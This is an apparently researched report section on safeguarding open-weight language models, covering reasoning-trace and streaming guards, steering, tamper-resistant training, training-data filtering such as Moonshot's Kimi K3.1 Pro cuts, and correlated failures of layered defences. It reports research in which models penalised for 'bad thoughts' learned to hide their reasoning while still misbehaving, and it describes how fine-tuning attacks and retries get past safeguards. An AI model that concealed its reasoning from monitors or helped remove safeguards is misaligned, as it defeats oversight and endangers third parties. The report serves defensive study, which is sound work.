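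The closed-model column is the fairer test because ReasoningShield was trained on traces from the four open models. Part of its advantage comes from good instructions. On the open models' traces, GPT-4o scored 76.0% with Llama Guard 3's instructions and 87.8% with ReasoningShield's.

The larger ReasoningShield takes almost six seconds because it writes about 260 tokens of analysis before its verdict. Li, Wang and colleagues timed it with standard software and recommend a faster program for real use. A host can also hide some of the delay by having the main model write its answer while the guard runs, then withholding the answer until the verdict arrives. Even so, this design acts only after the host has spent the compute to generate the whole trace.

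### Checking text as it streams

Most chat services show a reply as the model writes it, so a guard that checks only the finished reply is too late to stop users from reading harmful text. A streaming guard, such as Anthropic's exchange classifier, checks the reply during generation. Its basic limitation, as *FreoStream* (2026) points out, is that it has to judge each token without knowing what comes next.

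Alibaba's Qwen3Guard has one version that reads complete text and another that reads text as it streams. According to the Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), the streaming version labels each token safe, controversial or unsafe. It raises a flag only when two tokens in a row are labeled controversial or unsafe, so one odd token doesn't stop a reply.

To train it, the developers needed to know where each harmful reply first became harmful. They found these points automatically:

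1. Cut the reply off after each token and have several models continue it.
2. Mark the cut as suspicious if at least 85% of the continuations are unsafe or controversial.
3. Have a large model judge the text up to the cut, without guessing what might follow.
4. Find the first cut that fails both tests, and give that token and all later ones the original label of the reply.

The third step is necessary because models sometimes continue a harmless opening in a harmful way.

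The Qwen Team measured the detection delay against human labels. In almost 86% of 813 replies without reasoning, the guard's first flag fell in the sentence that people had marked as the first unsafe one. In about 66.8% of 569 replies with a reasoning trace, it detected unsafe content within 128 tokens, which is roughly 100 English words, or 2.6 seconds of output from a model that writes 50 tokens a second. Users who can watch the trace could read all of it before the guard reacts. If the host hides the trace, a late flag wastes some computation but reveals nothing, provided it comes before the answer.

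On ordinary English replies, the 4-billion-parameter streaming version was slightly less accurate than the version that reads complete text, with an average F1 of 81.8% compared with 83.7%. On reasoning traces it did slightly better, with 85.4% compared with 84.0%. The Qwen Team warns that it may make more mistakes on ambiguous passages early in a reply and in less common languages, and that attackers may get past it by rewording or disguising text.

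Checking each token once also takes much less computation than repeatedly running an ordinary guard. If a host reruns a guard on the whole reply so far after every 32 tokens, a 3,200-token reply requires 100 runs. Unless the guard can reuse earlier calculations, it processes 161,600 tokens, about 50 times the length of the reply.

Other designs check larger pieces of text. *SentGuard* (2026) checks roughly a sentence at a time, and each check takes 36 milliseconds. If the model paused for every check, 16 checks would add 576 milliseconds. Instead, the model writes the next sentence while SentGuard checks the previous one, and SentGuard holds back each sentence until it passes. Because the checks are faster than the writing, the total added delay is 36 milliseconds.

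A guard can also act before any harmful text appears. StreamGuard, from *Predict, Don't React* (2026), estimates how harmful the likely continuations of a partial reply would be. In the paper's tests, it intervened on time more often and missed fewer unsafe replies than a comparable guard trained to find the point where harm begins. It may, however, stop a trace that would have ended in a refusal. *Withholding the Completing Chunk* (2026) instead describes a text filter that is guaranteed to give the same result on streamed text as its specified check gives on buffered text. The guarantee covers only a narrow policy stated in advance, and the filter cannot recognise paraphrases or context as a trained guard can.

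### Stopping, steering or switching models

When a monitor finds a problem, the host can stop the reply. This takes little compute, but the user gets nothing, even if the request was legitimate. Other methods are designed to produce a safe reply instead.

One way to respond when a monitor flags something is to go back and try again. The Qwen Team combined its streaming guard with a system called CARE, which holds back the latest 40 tokens. If the guard flags something, CARE deletes the recent text, prompts the model to reflect and lets it continue, retrying up to five times. With the small open-weight model Qwen3-4B in reasoning mode, the share of safe replies to a set of mostly harmful prompts rose from 43.8% to 72.0%, as judged by a much larger Qwen model. Users waited for an average of 101 extra tokens.

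SafeThink works on the trace one step at a time. Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps*, describe the process:

1. The model proposes the next step of its reasoning.
2. A guard, Llama Guard 3 in the main tests, scores the trace including that step.
3. If the score is high enough, the model carries on.
4. Otherwise, the program discards the step, inserts the words "Wait, think safely" and has the model try again.

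Ghosal and colleagues tested this on six open models that accept images as well as text. On average, the share of jailbreak attempts that succeeded fell from 44.0% to 5.3%, counting harmful content in either the trace or the answer. Accuracy on a visual mathematics test stayed at about 63.5%. Replies that had taken about 7 to 9 seconds took 0.1 to 0.6 seconds longer. Preventing the model from reasoning at all lowered the success rate only to 31.1% and reduced accuracy by 9 percentage points.

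Correcting the first one to three steps was usually enough, since later reasoning tends to follow the plan the model has already made. When the program only sampled more versions of a step, even the best of 20 stayed below the safety threshold on average, but two were enough once it had inserted the phrase. These results may be optimistic, because the researchers chose the phrase using examples from the same four collections of jailbreaks and did not test attacks designed to defeat SafeThink.

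Li, Hou and colleagues proposed changing the model's activations, which linear probes only read. Their method, adaptive multi-principle steering, has four steps:

1. For each of the twenty principles, collect prompts that led the model to produce unsafe text, and have it write safer replies to the same prompts.
2. Average the activations for the unsafe cases and for the safe ones, and calculate the direction from the unsafe average to the safe one.
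3. When a new prompt arrives, check which of the two averages its activations are closer to.
4. For every principle where they are closer to the unsafe average, push the activations in the safe direction.

The last step follows the formula

h_new = h + α × (sum of v_k over the principles that apply)

Here h is the list of activations, v_k is the direction for principle k, and α sets the strength of the change. The change is made once, before the model starts its trace, so it can't adapt to what the model writes later. It slows generation by only a few percent.

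The researchers tested it on three small open models, using 2,000 prompts from sources they had not used to calculate the directions. The last column averages the models' scores on three tests of general ability:

| Model | Unsafe traces | Unsafe answers | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 336 → 158 | 425 → 342 | 55.2% → 49.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 598 → 370 | 632 → 348 | 74.4% → 72.7% |
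| MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | 322 → 120 | 314 → 163 | 63.0% → 54.4% |

Steering made every model safer, but two of the three lost a substantial part of their general ability. Selecting the relevant principles seems important. In a small test of 20 prompts, steering cut the 1.5-billion-parameter model's unsafe rate from 60% to 15%, but only to 55% when the researchers applied all twenty directions to every prompt. Another variant made the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model write repetitive nonsense, which the judge scored as safe. A host that adopts steering should therefore check that replies are still useful as well as safe.

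Finally, the host can switch to a safer model, as Anthropic does by default for flagged requests to Fable 5. The second model has to process the conversation and reason from the beginning, so the user waits longer and the host pays twice for part of the work. The host should discard the flagged reasoning trace, since passing it on would give the second model the harmful details.

### How far to trust a trace

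Harmful instructions in a reasoning trace are dangerous whether or not they influenced the answer, so a monitor that looks only for such content can work even if the trace does not accurately record how the model reached its answer. The record must be accurate if the monitor uses it to predict what the model will do or to learn how the model interpreted the user's purpose.

Traces are not always accurate in this sense. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) cites evidence that they can be misleading or fabricated. It also cites research in which models further trained on harmless tasks such as mathematics reasoned their way into complying with harmful requests. A monitor that accepted their justifications would make the same mistake. Because traces can be inaccurate, Li, Hou and colleagues limit their conclusions to the visible text.

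Training can make traces less informative. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports earlier research in which models penalised for "bad thoughts" in their traces could learn to hide their thinking while still misbehaving. A model can avoid the penalty by changing what it writes in the trace without changing its behaviour. OpenAI therefore put no direct training pressure on the traces of its two gpt-oss models, so that other developers could monitor them. The drawback is that the traces can contain material that breaks OpenAI's safety policies.

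In one experiment, the Qwen Team trained Qwen3-4B using Qwen3Guard's verdicts on both its reasoning traces and its answers. When the reward depended only on safety, the model refused 95.2% of the test prompts in reasoning mode. When the reward also covered helpfulness and discouraged refusals, the refusal rate was 6.2%, and the share of replies that a separate guard model rated safe rose from 59.0% to 97.4%. The tests covered safety, refusals and general ability, but not whether the traces still revealed harmful reasoning when it occurred.

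This matters for open-weight models because anyone can train them further. A host that serves a modified copy cannot assume that the copy's traces are as informative as the original's, even if the original developer deliberately avoided shaping the original's traces during training.

### When another company hosts the model

Someone who runs the weights themselves can leave out the monitor and read every reasoning trace. A company that hosts the model for others can monitor it as closely as the developer could, because the company has the requests, traces, answers and activations. The company can also hide the trace from users, hold back text until a guard model has checked it, and stop or redirect a reply.

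The host has to set up this monitoring itself. OpenAI says some companies using gpt-oss will need extra safeguards to reproduce the protections built into OpenAI's own services. They can use open-weight tools for this. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* explains how to run gpt-oss-safeguard on a company's own infrastructure, and Qwen3Guard's licence allows anyone to use it.

A separate guard still works if the host serves a copy of the model that no longer refuses, because the guard checks the text itself. Steering depends more on the particular model. Li, Hou and colleagues calculated the steering directions separately for each model, so a host that changes the weights may have to recalculate them.

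## Making safeguards survive changes to the weights

Refusal training rarely survives further training or edits to a model's weights. Researchers have developed two main responses. Tamper-resistant training simulates attacks on the weights and adjusts the model to make such attacks less effective. Data filtering keeps dangerous material out of the training data, which leaves less for an attacker to recover.

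### Why refusals disappear and abilities remain

Refusal training changes how a model uses its knowledge much more than it changes the knowledge itself. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes a 2023 study that described the effect of fine-tuning as a "wrapper" on top of abilities that remain in the model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey from November, describes safety fine-tuning the same way.

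Safety training is easy to undo. Suppose it raises the probability that a reply to a harmful request opens with a refusal from 20% to 99%. In log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), this is an increase from −1.4 to 4.6, or about 6. Further training that lowers the log-odds by 6 restores the old behaviour. This further training doesn't have to teach the model any chemistry or programming, because safety training never removed that knowledge.

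Safety training changes a model in similar ways for many kinds of harmful request, so fine-tuning on a few examples can undo the change for all of them. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) cites research in which ten harmful examples were enough. Fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken refusals, so a company may weaken them by accident when it adapts a model to its own documents. Even deep safety alignment does not reliably survive further training. Other attacks skip training and suppress the part of the model's internal activity that leads to refusals.

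### Training against a simulated attacker

Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR) was an early attempt to make safeguards withstand fine-tuning. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, built it as one training loop inside another:

1. Give the model an initial safeguard. To suppress dangerous knowledge, for example, train the model until its activations on dangerous text look like random numbers.
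2. In the inner loop, copy the weights and fine-tune the copy as an attacker would, for 64 steps.
3. In the outer loop, check how useful the attacked copy is for the dangerous subject, and adjust the original weights to make it less useful.
4. In the same adjustment, preserve the original model's performance on ordinary text.
5. Repeat the process with other simulated attacks. The main experiments did this 750 times.

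The outer loop looks for weights θ that minimise

λ_TR × average of L_TR(attack(θ)) + λ_retain × L_retain(θ)

The average runs over the simulated attacks, and attack(θ) stands for the weights after an attack. L_TR is low when the attacked model is still useless for the dangerous subject. L_retain is low when the model the developer will release predicts ordinary text well and keeps its activations on that text close to their earlier values. The two λ values set the balance between the two terms, and for biology and cybersecurity, Tamirisa and colleagues gave the first term four times the weight of the second.

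Calculating exactly how a change to θ affects the weights at the end of an attack would take a lot of compute, so TAR treats the attack as a fixed displacement. If a weight starts at 2 and the attack moves it to 5, TAR calculates which way to move the 5 and applies the same change to the 2. This works only if an attack on the adjusted weight would follow much the same path.

The choice of the loss L_TR also matters. When the outer loop tried to increase the attacker's error, the model learned to make the error very large for the first few steps of an attack, but the error then fell again. TAR instead maximises entropy, which is highest when the model gives every next token the same probability. With this loss, the simulated attacks eventually failed at every step.

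Tamirisa and colleagues applied TAR to Llama-3-8B and then attacked it with up to 26 kinds of fine-tuning, most of them 500 steps long. They measured dangerous knowledge with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of multiple-choice questions on expert topics related to weapons and cyberattacks. Guessing gives a score of 25%.

| Subject | Undefended model | Best alternative defence, after attacks | TAR, before attacks | TAR, after attacks | General knowledge, undefended → TAR |
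|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5% | 61.3% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 67.3% → 54.7% |
| Chemical security | 47.8% | 44.3% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 68.2% → 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 41.3% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 68.2% → 60.7% |

On average, TAR kept scores on dangerous knowledge near the level of guessing but lowered general knowledge scores by about 10 points. A version meant to protect refusals was much less effective. After fine-tuning attacks, jailbreaks succeeded against it 63.9% of the time, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary refusal-trained model.

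### What retesting found

The averages did not show how often individual attacks succeeded. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) ran three of TAR's original attacks five times each with the original code, changing only the random seed, which affects details such as the order of the training examples. The most successful run of each attack raised the biosecurity score above 60%, close to the undefended model's score. Another defence, RepNoise, failed in the same way. Its developers had turned off shuffling of the training data in their own evaluation, so every repeat gave an identical result.

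An attacker needs only one successful run. If an attack works 30% of the time, five attempts give an 83% chance that at least one succeeds (1 − 0.7⁵). A test of a safeguard should therefore report the worst result over repeated attacks as well as the average.

Qi, Wei and colleagues also made attacks on TAR more reliable by using a standard training program instead of TAR's own and slightly changing the training settings. TAR worked partly by making the first steps of an attack unstable, so that the attacker's training damaged the model. Once the training was stable, much of the protection disappeared. An early version of the TAR paper claimed resistance to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning, but the later version claims only hundreds.

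The official test understated how much biosecurity knowledge the first public TAR model had. Even without an attack, the model scored about 25% on biosecurity questions in the official format but over 45% when the same questions came in its usual chat format. The TAR team released a second version that fixed this, but it often wrote nonsense in reply to harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?" and scored 4.8% on school mathematics problems, against 74.4% for the undefended model. TAR's original evaluation had measured general ability with multiple-choice questions, which a model can answer without writing coherent text. The second version also answered more harmful requests on other subjects, with the rate rising from 4.3% to 18.8% on one test.

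Qi, Wei and colleagues compared such defences to safes rather than dismissing them as worthless. Some safes are rated to withstand an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes. Such a rating is useful to a buyer because it specifies the tools and the time.

### Attackers who train for longer

An attacker who fails after 500 training steps can also keep training. In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) applied six defences to four open-weight models and attacked each combination at three training speeds, for 72 runs in total. They kept the attack the same throughout and measured harmfulness 21 times during each run, scoring from 0 to 1 how useful a reply was to someone making a harmful request.

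All 72 defended models were more harmful after the attack than before it, by an average of 0.372. On Llama-3.1-8B at the fastest training speed, the six defended models finished with harmfulness scores between 0.515 and 0.527, while the undefended model finished at 0.528. One defence kept harmfulness from rising above 0.069 on one model, but it had already reduced that model's general ability score from 0.664 to 0.425 before the attack.

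Some of the defences try to ensure that an attack that makes the model harmful also makes it incompetent. This only partly worked. In one run of a defence called CTRAP, the attack raised harmfulness from 0.028 to 0.521 but lowered general ability only from 0.574 to 0.501.

Zloczower and colleagues attribute the pattern to the order of events. The developer has to choose a limited attack to train against, and the attacker chooses how long to train after seeing the released weights. A longer simulation would help, but each extra step makes the defender's training more expensive. PATCHER, the method proposed in *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks*, reduces the cost by simulating one long attack and reusing the resulting change in the weights, δ, for many rounds of defence. Its loss is

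α × L(θ + δ) + (1 − α) × L(θ)

where L is low when the model gives safe replies. The first term trains the model to stay safe after the attack, and the second to stay safe without one.

The paper also derives an upper limit on the error in this kind of training when the steps are small:

η × [M₁ × T_real + M₂ × G × (T_real − T_simulated)]

T_real and T_simulated are the lengths of the real and simulated attacks, η is the step size, and M₁, M₂ and G are constants. A longer simulation shrinks the second term, but the first term grows with the length of the real attack whatever the defender does, so the theory doesn't guarantee protection against an attack of unlimited length.

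In tests on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, PATCHER's results depended heavily on the attacker's data. After fine-tuning on one harmful dataset, the model protected with PATCHER complied with 18.2% of a set of harmful requests, compared with 56.0% for the model given ordinary safety training. With another dataset, the figures were 71.4% and 76.1%, respectively. TAR did worse than ordinary safety training in both cases, at 91.2% and 97.0%.

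### TamperBench

These studies used different attacks and measures, which makes it hard to compare their defences. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) introduces a common test and applies it to 21 open-weight models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. The test includes nine forms of tampering. Two fine-tune the model on harmless data, as an ordinary business might, six use harmful data in various ways, and one disturbs the model's internal activity while it runs.

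For each pairing of a model and an attack, the test proceeds as follows:

1. Measure the untouched model's harmfulness and general ability.
2. Run the attack 40 times, with an automatic search for more effective settings.
3. Discard any run that lowers the general ability score by more than 10% of its original value.
4. Report the most harmful result that remains.

The third step is necessary because an attack can damage a model so badly that it is no longer useful for misuse. Without the limit, the search for maximum harmfulness reduced Qwen3-8B's general score from 59% to 18%. A model in that state may comply with every request but give little useful help.

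For each of the 21 models, at least one attack raised harmfulness above 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1 while keeping general ability within the limit. Five of the models were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with published defences. Of these defences, TAR had the clearest effect, lowering the highest harmfulness score from 0.88 to 0.76. But even before any attack, the TAR model scored only about 0.18 on general ability, compared with 0.45 for the undefended model, partly because it failed to give answers in the requested format.

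Hossain and colleagues tested seven defences on three models, and none withstood the full set of attacks while preserving general ability. They also tried a much weaker attack, limited to 64 steps with 2% harmful data. After they tuned a defence called Booster against this attack, harmfulness on Qwen3-8B was 0.07, compared with 0.56 without the defence. On the base version of Llama-3-8B, harmfulness fell only from 0.56 to 0.41. Such defences may therefore be worth including to protect honest users whose fine-tuning data happens to contain some harmful text, even though they fail against a determined attacker.

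Larger models were no safer in a preliminary test. One type of harmful fine-tuning raised the harmfulness score of Llama-3-70B-Instruct to 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8-billion-parameter version. The larger model's greater ability probably makes its harmful replies more useful. But the leading open-weight models are far larger than 70 billion parameters, and TamperBench's published results cover only defences that protect refusals, not models that never learned the dangerous material.

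### Leaving the knowledge out

O'Brien and colleagues tested data filtering by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on about 550 billion tokens of text. The models differed only in what the researchers had removed from the training data. The filtering targeted knowledge related to biological weapons, which they measured with the biology part of the WMDP benchmark.

The filter has two stages. The first is a list of keywords that a language model extracted from 24,453 scientific documents on relevant topics. More than 90% of the training documents contain fewer than two of these keywords and go straight into the training data. The second stage is a small classifier that discards any remaining documents it labels dangerous. It used less than 1% as much computation as training the model.

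The strictest version skipped the second stage and discarded every document with two or more keywords, which removed 8.42% of the documents in the main training phase and 9.36% in a final phase with more scientific text. Keyword rules like this work badly on users' requests, but false alarms matter less here. The developer loses one harmless document, and many others contain the same information, whereas a user who is wrongly refused loses the answer they needed.

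The filtered models scored much lower on dangerous biology and showed no apparent loss of ability outside biology. O'Brien and colleagues tested whether the knowledge would come back by fine-tuning the models on papers about the missing subject for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models resisted relearning it long after the best defences added after training had failed. Fine-tuning on unrelated, harmless text had no effect on them.

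Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the original WMDP biology questions, so the researchers removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a harder version of the test that didn't show the options side by side. Attacks on the filtered models' internal activity raised scores on the multiple-choice version but not on the harder one, which suggests that the attacks mostly improved the models' guessing.

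To measure how well the filtered models could use information supplied in the prompt, O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. The models answered them well when the prompt included the abstract. A defence called circuit breaking, which trains a model to scramble its activations on harmful text, had the opposite strengths:

| Test | Filtering alone | Circuit breaking alone |
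|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on dangerous biology | Resists for up to 10,000 steps | Fails much sooner |
| Fine-tuning on harmless text | Unaffected | Fails quickly |
| Prompt contains the missing information | Fails | Resists |
| Fine-tuning and information in the prompt | Fails | Fails |

Using both defences protected against the first three cases, but no combination withstood the fourth. In that fourth case, much of the danger depends on how easily the attacker can find the information. If a search tool can supply it, the attacker could have read it without the model, although the model might still help them understand and apply it.

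The fine-tuning attack took about 17 hours on two high-end graphics processors, so computing power would not deter many people from going past 10,000 steps. O'Brien and colleagues expect good training data to be harder to get. The WMDP questions and datasets cost over $200,000 to make and contain only fairly harmless material. A collection of truly dangerous instructions would require rarer expertise. Nobody has measured how large or how good such a collection would have to be.

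The experiment also used models that performed well below the best of their size, and it tested mainly factual knowledge, which is only part of what someone would need to make a weapon. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) offers some evidence about larger models. Removing individual tokens instead of whole documents suppressed the unwanted ability with less damage to other abilities, and the method became more effective as models grew. According to the paper, this trend could reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter misses or from a few supplied in the prompt.

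Filtering has to happen before or during training, so it cannot protect a model that already exists. A developer who finds a gap in the filter would have to train a new model.

### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026, Moonshot applied data filtering to a leading open-weight model and published a comparison of the results. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reported that the company announced the reduction in the model's hacking ability amid growing fears about AI-assisted hacking. According to Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), Moonshot had noticed that the model got steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws as its later training grew. The company traced this to security material in the general data for the middle phase of training and to security tasks in reinforcement learning. For the open release, it removed both and kept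 the general coding tasks.

Moonshot tested the effect using recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel, with the software's usual defences switched on. For each task, the model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to run code of its choice on the target. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the scores in the second column below. The third column is an inference from those four scores, which all match whole numbers of tasks out of 21.

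| Model | Tasks solved | Out of 21 |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% | 19 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% | 18 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% | 17 |
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% | 7 |

If there were 21 tasks, the 9.5-percentage-point reduction amounts to just two tasks, which could easily be chance. Moonshot may have used 42 tasks or some other multiple of 21, but a small test would still leave the size of the effect very uncertain. The scores are much better evidence that filtering left most of the skill in place. The unfiltered version gained 57.2 points over Kimi K3, and the released model gained 47.7.

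The scores may understate the effect, because a model that already solves nearly every task leaves little room for a difference to show. Here the share of failed tasks doubled from 9.5% to 19%, and harder tasks might reveal a wider gap. However, the effect is smaller than the scores indicate for an attacker who can keep trying. If every task were equally hard and each attempt independent, the two versions would succeed on about 54% and 43% of single attempts, and both would solve more than 99% of tasks within ten attempts. Real tasks vary in difficulty, so the gap would close more slowly.

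Maier does not mention any test of whether fine-tuning could restore the missing skill. The filtering can't be called tamper-resistant without such a test, which developers can run before release using malicious fine-tuning. The Deep Ignorance result gives little reason for optimism here, because those models never saw the filtered material, whereas Kimi K3.1 Pro started from Kimi K3, which could already solve a third of the tasks. An attacker would build on that security knowledge and on much better general coding ability.

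Moonshot's stated aim was to keep an open release from advancing what AI can do in cyberattacks, which is more modest than making the model safe. The company said that Kimi K3.1 Pro was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. The figures are also consistent with an aim of not advancing what open-weight models can do, since the version without the cuts would have beaten DeepSeek's model on this test and the released version does not. But the margin is only one or two tasks, so the ranking could change if Moonshot ran the test again.

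### Rare facts and general skill

The difference between the biology and cybersecurity results probably comes more from the subjects than from the quality of the filters. O'Brien and colleagues argue that filtering works best on precise knowledge found in only a small share of the training documents. It works badly on general tendencies, such as producing toxic text or going along with harmful requests. Models trained on data with toxic material removed were not consistently harder to corrupt by fine-tuning, and some were easier to jailbreak.

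Exploiting software is a skill that relies on reading code, tracing how a program uses memory, and testing and correcting guesses. A model learns all of this from ordinary programming, so a training data filter that keeps general coding tasks also keeps most of what an attacker needs.

Filtering could affect some tasks much more than others, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a biology task requires five rare facts, and a model knows each one with a probability of 90%, so it knows all five 59% of the time. If filtering lowers each probability to 20%, that falls to 0.03%. Suppose also that an exploit takes ten steps, each with a 99% chance of success, for an overall success rate of 90%. If filtering affects only the one step that requires specialised security knowledge, and lowers its chance of success to 89%, the overall rate is still 81%.

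In real subjects, dangerous knowledge is harder to separate from general ability. Making a biological weapon also requires practical laboratory skill, and filtering would not remove general abilities such as planning and troubleshooting. Filtering might work better against some cyberattacks that depend on rare facts, such as details of industrial equipment whose manuals are hard to find. But the prompt can also supply specific information. In Moonshot's test, the model received the source code and a hint, which gave it much of the specific information it needed. Real attackers can often supply such information too, because the code of widely used software such as the Linux kernel is public.

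A developer could remove more by also filtering general programming data, but this would ruin the model for its main commercial use. It would also hurt defenders, who need the same skill to find flaws before attackers do. Moonshot argued that open models can help teams check old code that rarely gets a security review. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* explains that a filter recognises text related to a dangerous subject, while an ideal filter would remove only the text that makes a model more capable of causing harm. These two kinds of text overlap enough in biology for filtering to be useful, but in cybersecurity much of the text that makes a model dangerous is ordinary code.

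## How the layers combine on a server and after download

Kimi K3.1 Pro kept most of its hacking skill after Moonshot filtered its training data, so preventing misuse of a model like this depends on the other layers. How well they work together depends on which ones are running and whether they miss the same requests.

### One request in five settings

Suppose someone asks an open-weight model for working code to break into a named hospital's patient records. On the developer's own service, an input classifier checks the request, the model decides whether to refuse, and an output classifier checks any reply. Assume that each of these three layers misses 10% of harmful requests and that their errors are independent. Out of 1,000 such requests:

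1. The input classifier stops 900 and passes 100 to the model.
2. The model refuses 90 and answers 10.
3. The output classifier stops 9 of the answers, so 1 reaches a user.

If three layers each miss 10% of harmful requests, and their misses are independent, then 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%, of harmful requests get past all three. If all three layers miss the same requests, the second and third add nothing, and 10% get through.

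| Where the model runs | Layers that act | Let through, independent errors | Let through, identical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's service | Input classifier, refusals, output classifier | 0.1% | 10% |
| Another host with one guard model | Guard model, refusals | 1% | 10% |
| Another host with no filters | Refusals | 10% | 10% |
| Private copy, unmodified | Refusals | 10% | 10% |
| Private copy with refusals removed | None | Close to 100% | Close to 100% |

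These figures count the requests a model complies with, even if it fails to complete them. For example, a modified model may attempt the hospital attack but lack the skill to carry it out.

Miss rates also depend on the attacker. In FAR.AI's tests, Kimi K3.1 Pro complied with up to 99.4% of harmful requests once the testers had bypassed its safeguards. If two independent serving layers still missed only 10% each, they would reduce that to about 1%, but they would not restrict someone running a private copy.

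Attackers can also try again. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, 1,000 independent attempts have a 63% chance of at least one success. If the host closes an account after 20 blocked requests, the chance falls to about 2%. With a private, unmodified copy that complies 10% of the time, 20 attempts have an 88% chance of at least one success, and there is no host to limit the number of attempts.

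### Why layers miss the same requests

Safety engineers often picture defence in depth as slices of Swiss cheese, where an accident happens only if the holes line up. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, consider ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time. All ten fail together in one of every ten billion cases if the failures are independent, and in 10% of cases if they are perfectly correlated.

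Real layers fall somewhere in between. For two layers with miss rates p₁ and p₂, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the share of requests that both miss:

p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

ρ is the correlation between the two layers' misses. If both miss rates are 10%, the joint miss rate is 1% + 9% × ρ. A correlation of 0.1 nearly doubles it, to 1.9%, and a correlation of 0.5 raises it to 5.5%.

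The layers' errors can be correlated because some harmful requests are harder to recognise than others. Suppose a tenth of harmful requests are well disguised, and each layer misses 82% of those but only 2% of the rest. Each layer still misses 10% overall. Even if the layers err independently within each group, three of them together miss 5.5% of harmful requests, 55 times the 0.1% in the first example.

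Layers built from the same data or policy can fail together. Two classifiers trained on the same collection of known jailbreaks are both likely to miss a way of disguising requests that the collection doesn't include. If a developer uses one written policy for both refusal training and the classifiers, requests for help with a harm that the policy omits can pass every layer, even if each layer applies the policy accurately.

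Another cause is judging a model's output with the same model or a closely related one. A model that mistakes a request for real weapons instructions for harmless fiction may make the same mistake when it acts as the guard. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that two related Llama models gave the same wrong answer to 97% of the benchmark questions that both got wrong. When more accurate models were wrong, they also tended to give the same wrong answer more often. The models were answering test questions, so this is indirect evidence about screening.

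A guard model from another developer should help, but it does not guarantee independent errors. In the same study, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer in 99.87% of the cases where both were wrong, although neither company had publicly stated any connection between them. Another option is to combine layers that use different information, such as a probe that reads activations and a classifier that reads text.

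Layers block fewer harmless requests in total when their errors overlap. If three layers each wrongly block 1% of harmless requests, together they block about 3% when their errors are independent, but only 1% when they all block the same requests. Ideally, the layers would wrongly block the same harmless requests but miss different harmful ones.

### Seven layers tested together

Alotaibi and Ahmed put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, an older open-weight model with weak refusal training. One was a guard model with 8 billion parameters. The others were two filters based on text statistics, two linear probes, a system prompt that encouraged refusals, and a program that ran altered copies of each request and took a vote. An automated attack adapted to whichever safeguards were in place and tried to get answers to 100 harmful requests, with three runs for each arrangement. The harmless requests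 in the last column deliberately resembled the harmful ones:

| Safeguards | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 8% |
| Guard model only | 3% | 26% |
| The other six together | 57% | 82% |
| All seven | 2% | 83% |

Adding six layers to the guard model made no measurable difference to this attack but more than tripled the wrong refusals. On a separate sample of 400 harmless prompts from OR-Bench, the full stack refused 398. Both sets contain prompts that sound suspicious, so the refusal rate for ordinary traffic would probably be lower.

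The guard model's result also depended on the attack. A different automated method, with a thirtieth of the search budget, succeeded 19% of the time. One text filter stopped every attack of one type and none of another. A layer that looks useless in the table could therefore still be useful, but these results give a host little reason to add layers without testing them.

Testing each layer separately made the whole stack look stronger than it was. With the guard excluded, 47% of the harmful requests got past all six remaining layers in separate tests, compared with 57% when the attack faced all six at once. Chance probably explains part of the gap, because a request counted towards the 47% only if six separate attacks all succeeded. Two filters that had almost no effect individually showed a similar gap, with 65% of requests getting past both in separate tests and 72% when the attack faced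 them together.

The estimate for wrong refusals was further off. Based on the separate tests, the seven layers together would refuse 60% of the harmless requests, but the assembled stack refused 83%. The stack refused 23 harmless requests that no layer had refused when tested alone. Some layers change the system prompt or the request, which alters what the model and the later layers receive.

The layers' failures were correlated, mostly because some requests were easier to get answered than others. These differences between requests accounted for 71% of the association between pairs of layers, excluding the guard model. Even with no safeguards, the results of two runs of the same attack had a correlation of 0.62, and no pair of layers clearly exceeded that. The experiment therefore can't show that any two kinds of safeguard share a weakness specific to them. On Llama-2-7B, which refuses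 more readily, attacks succeeded too rarely to test this.

### The same model with and without filters

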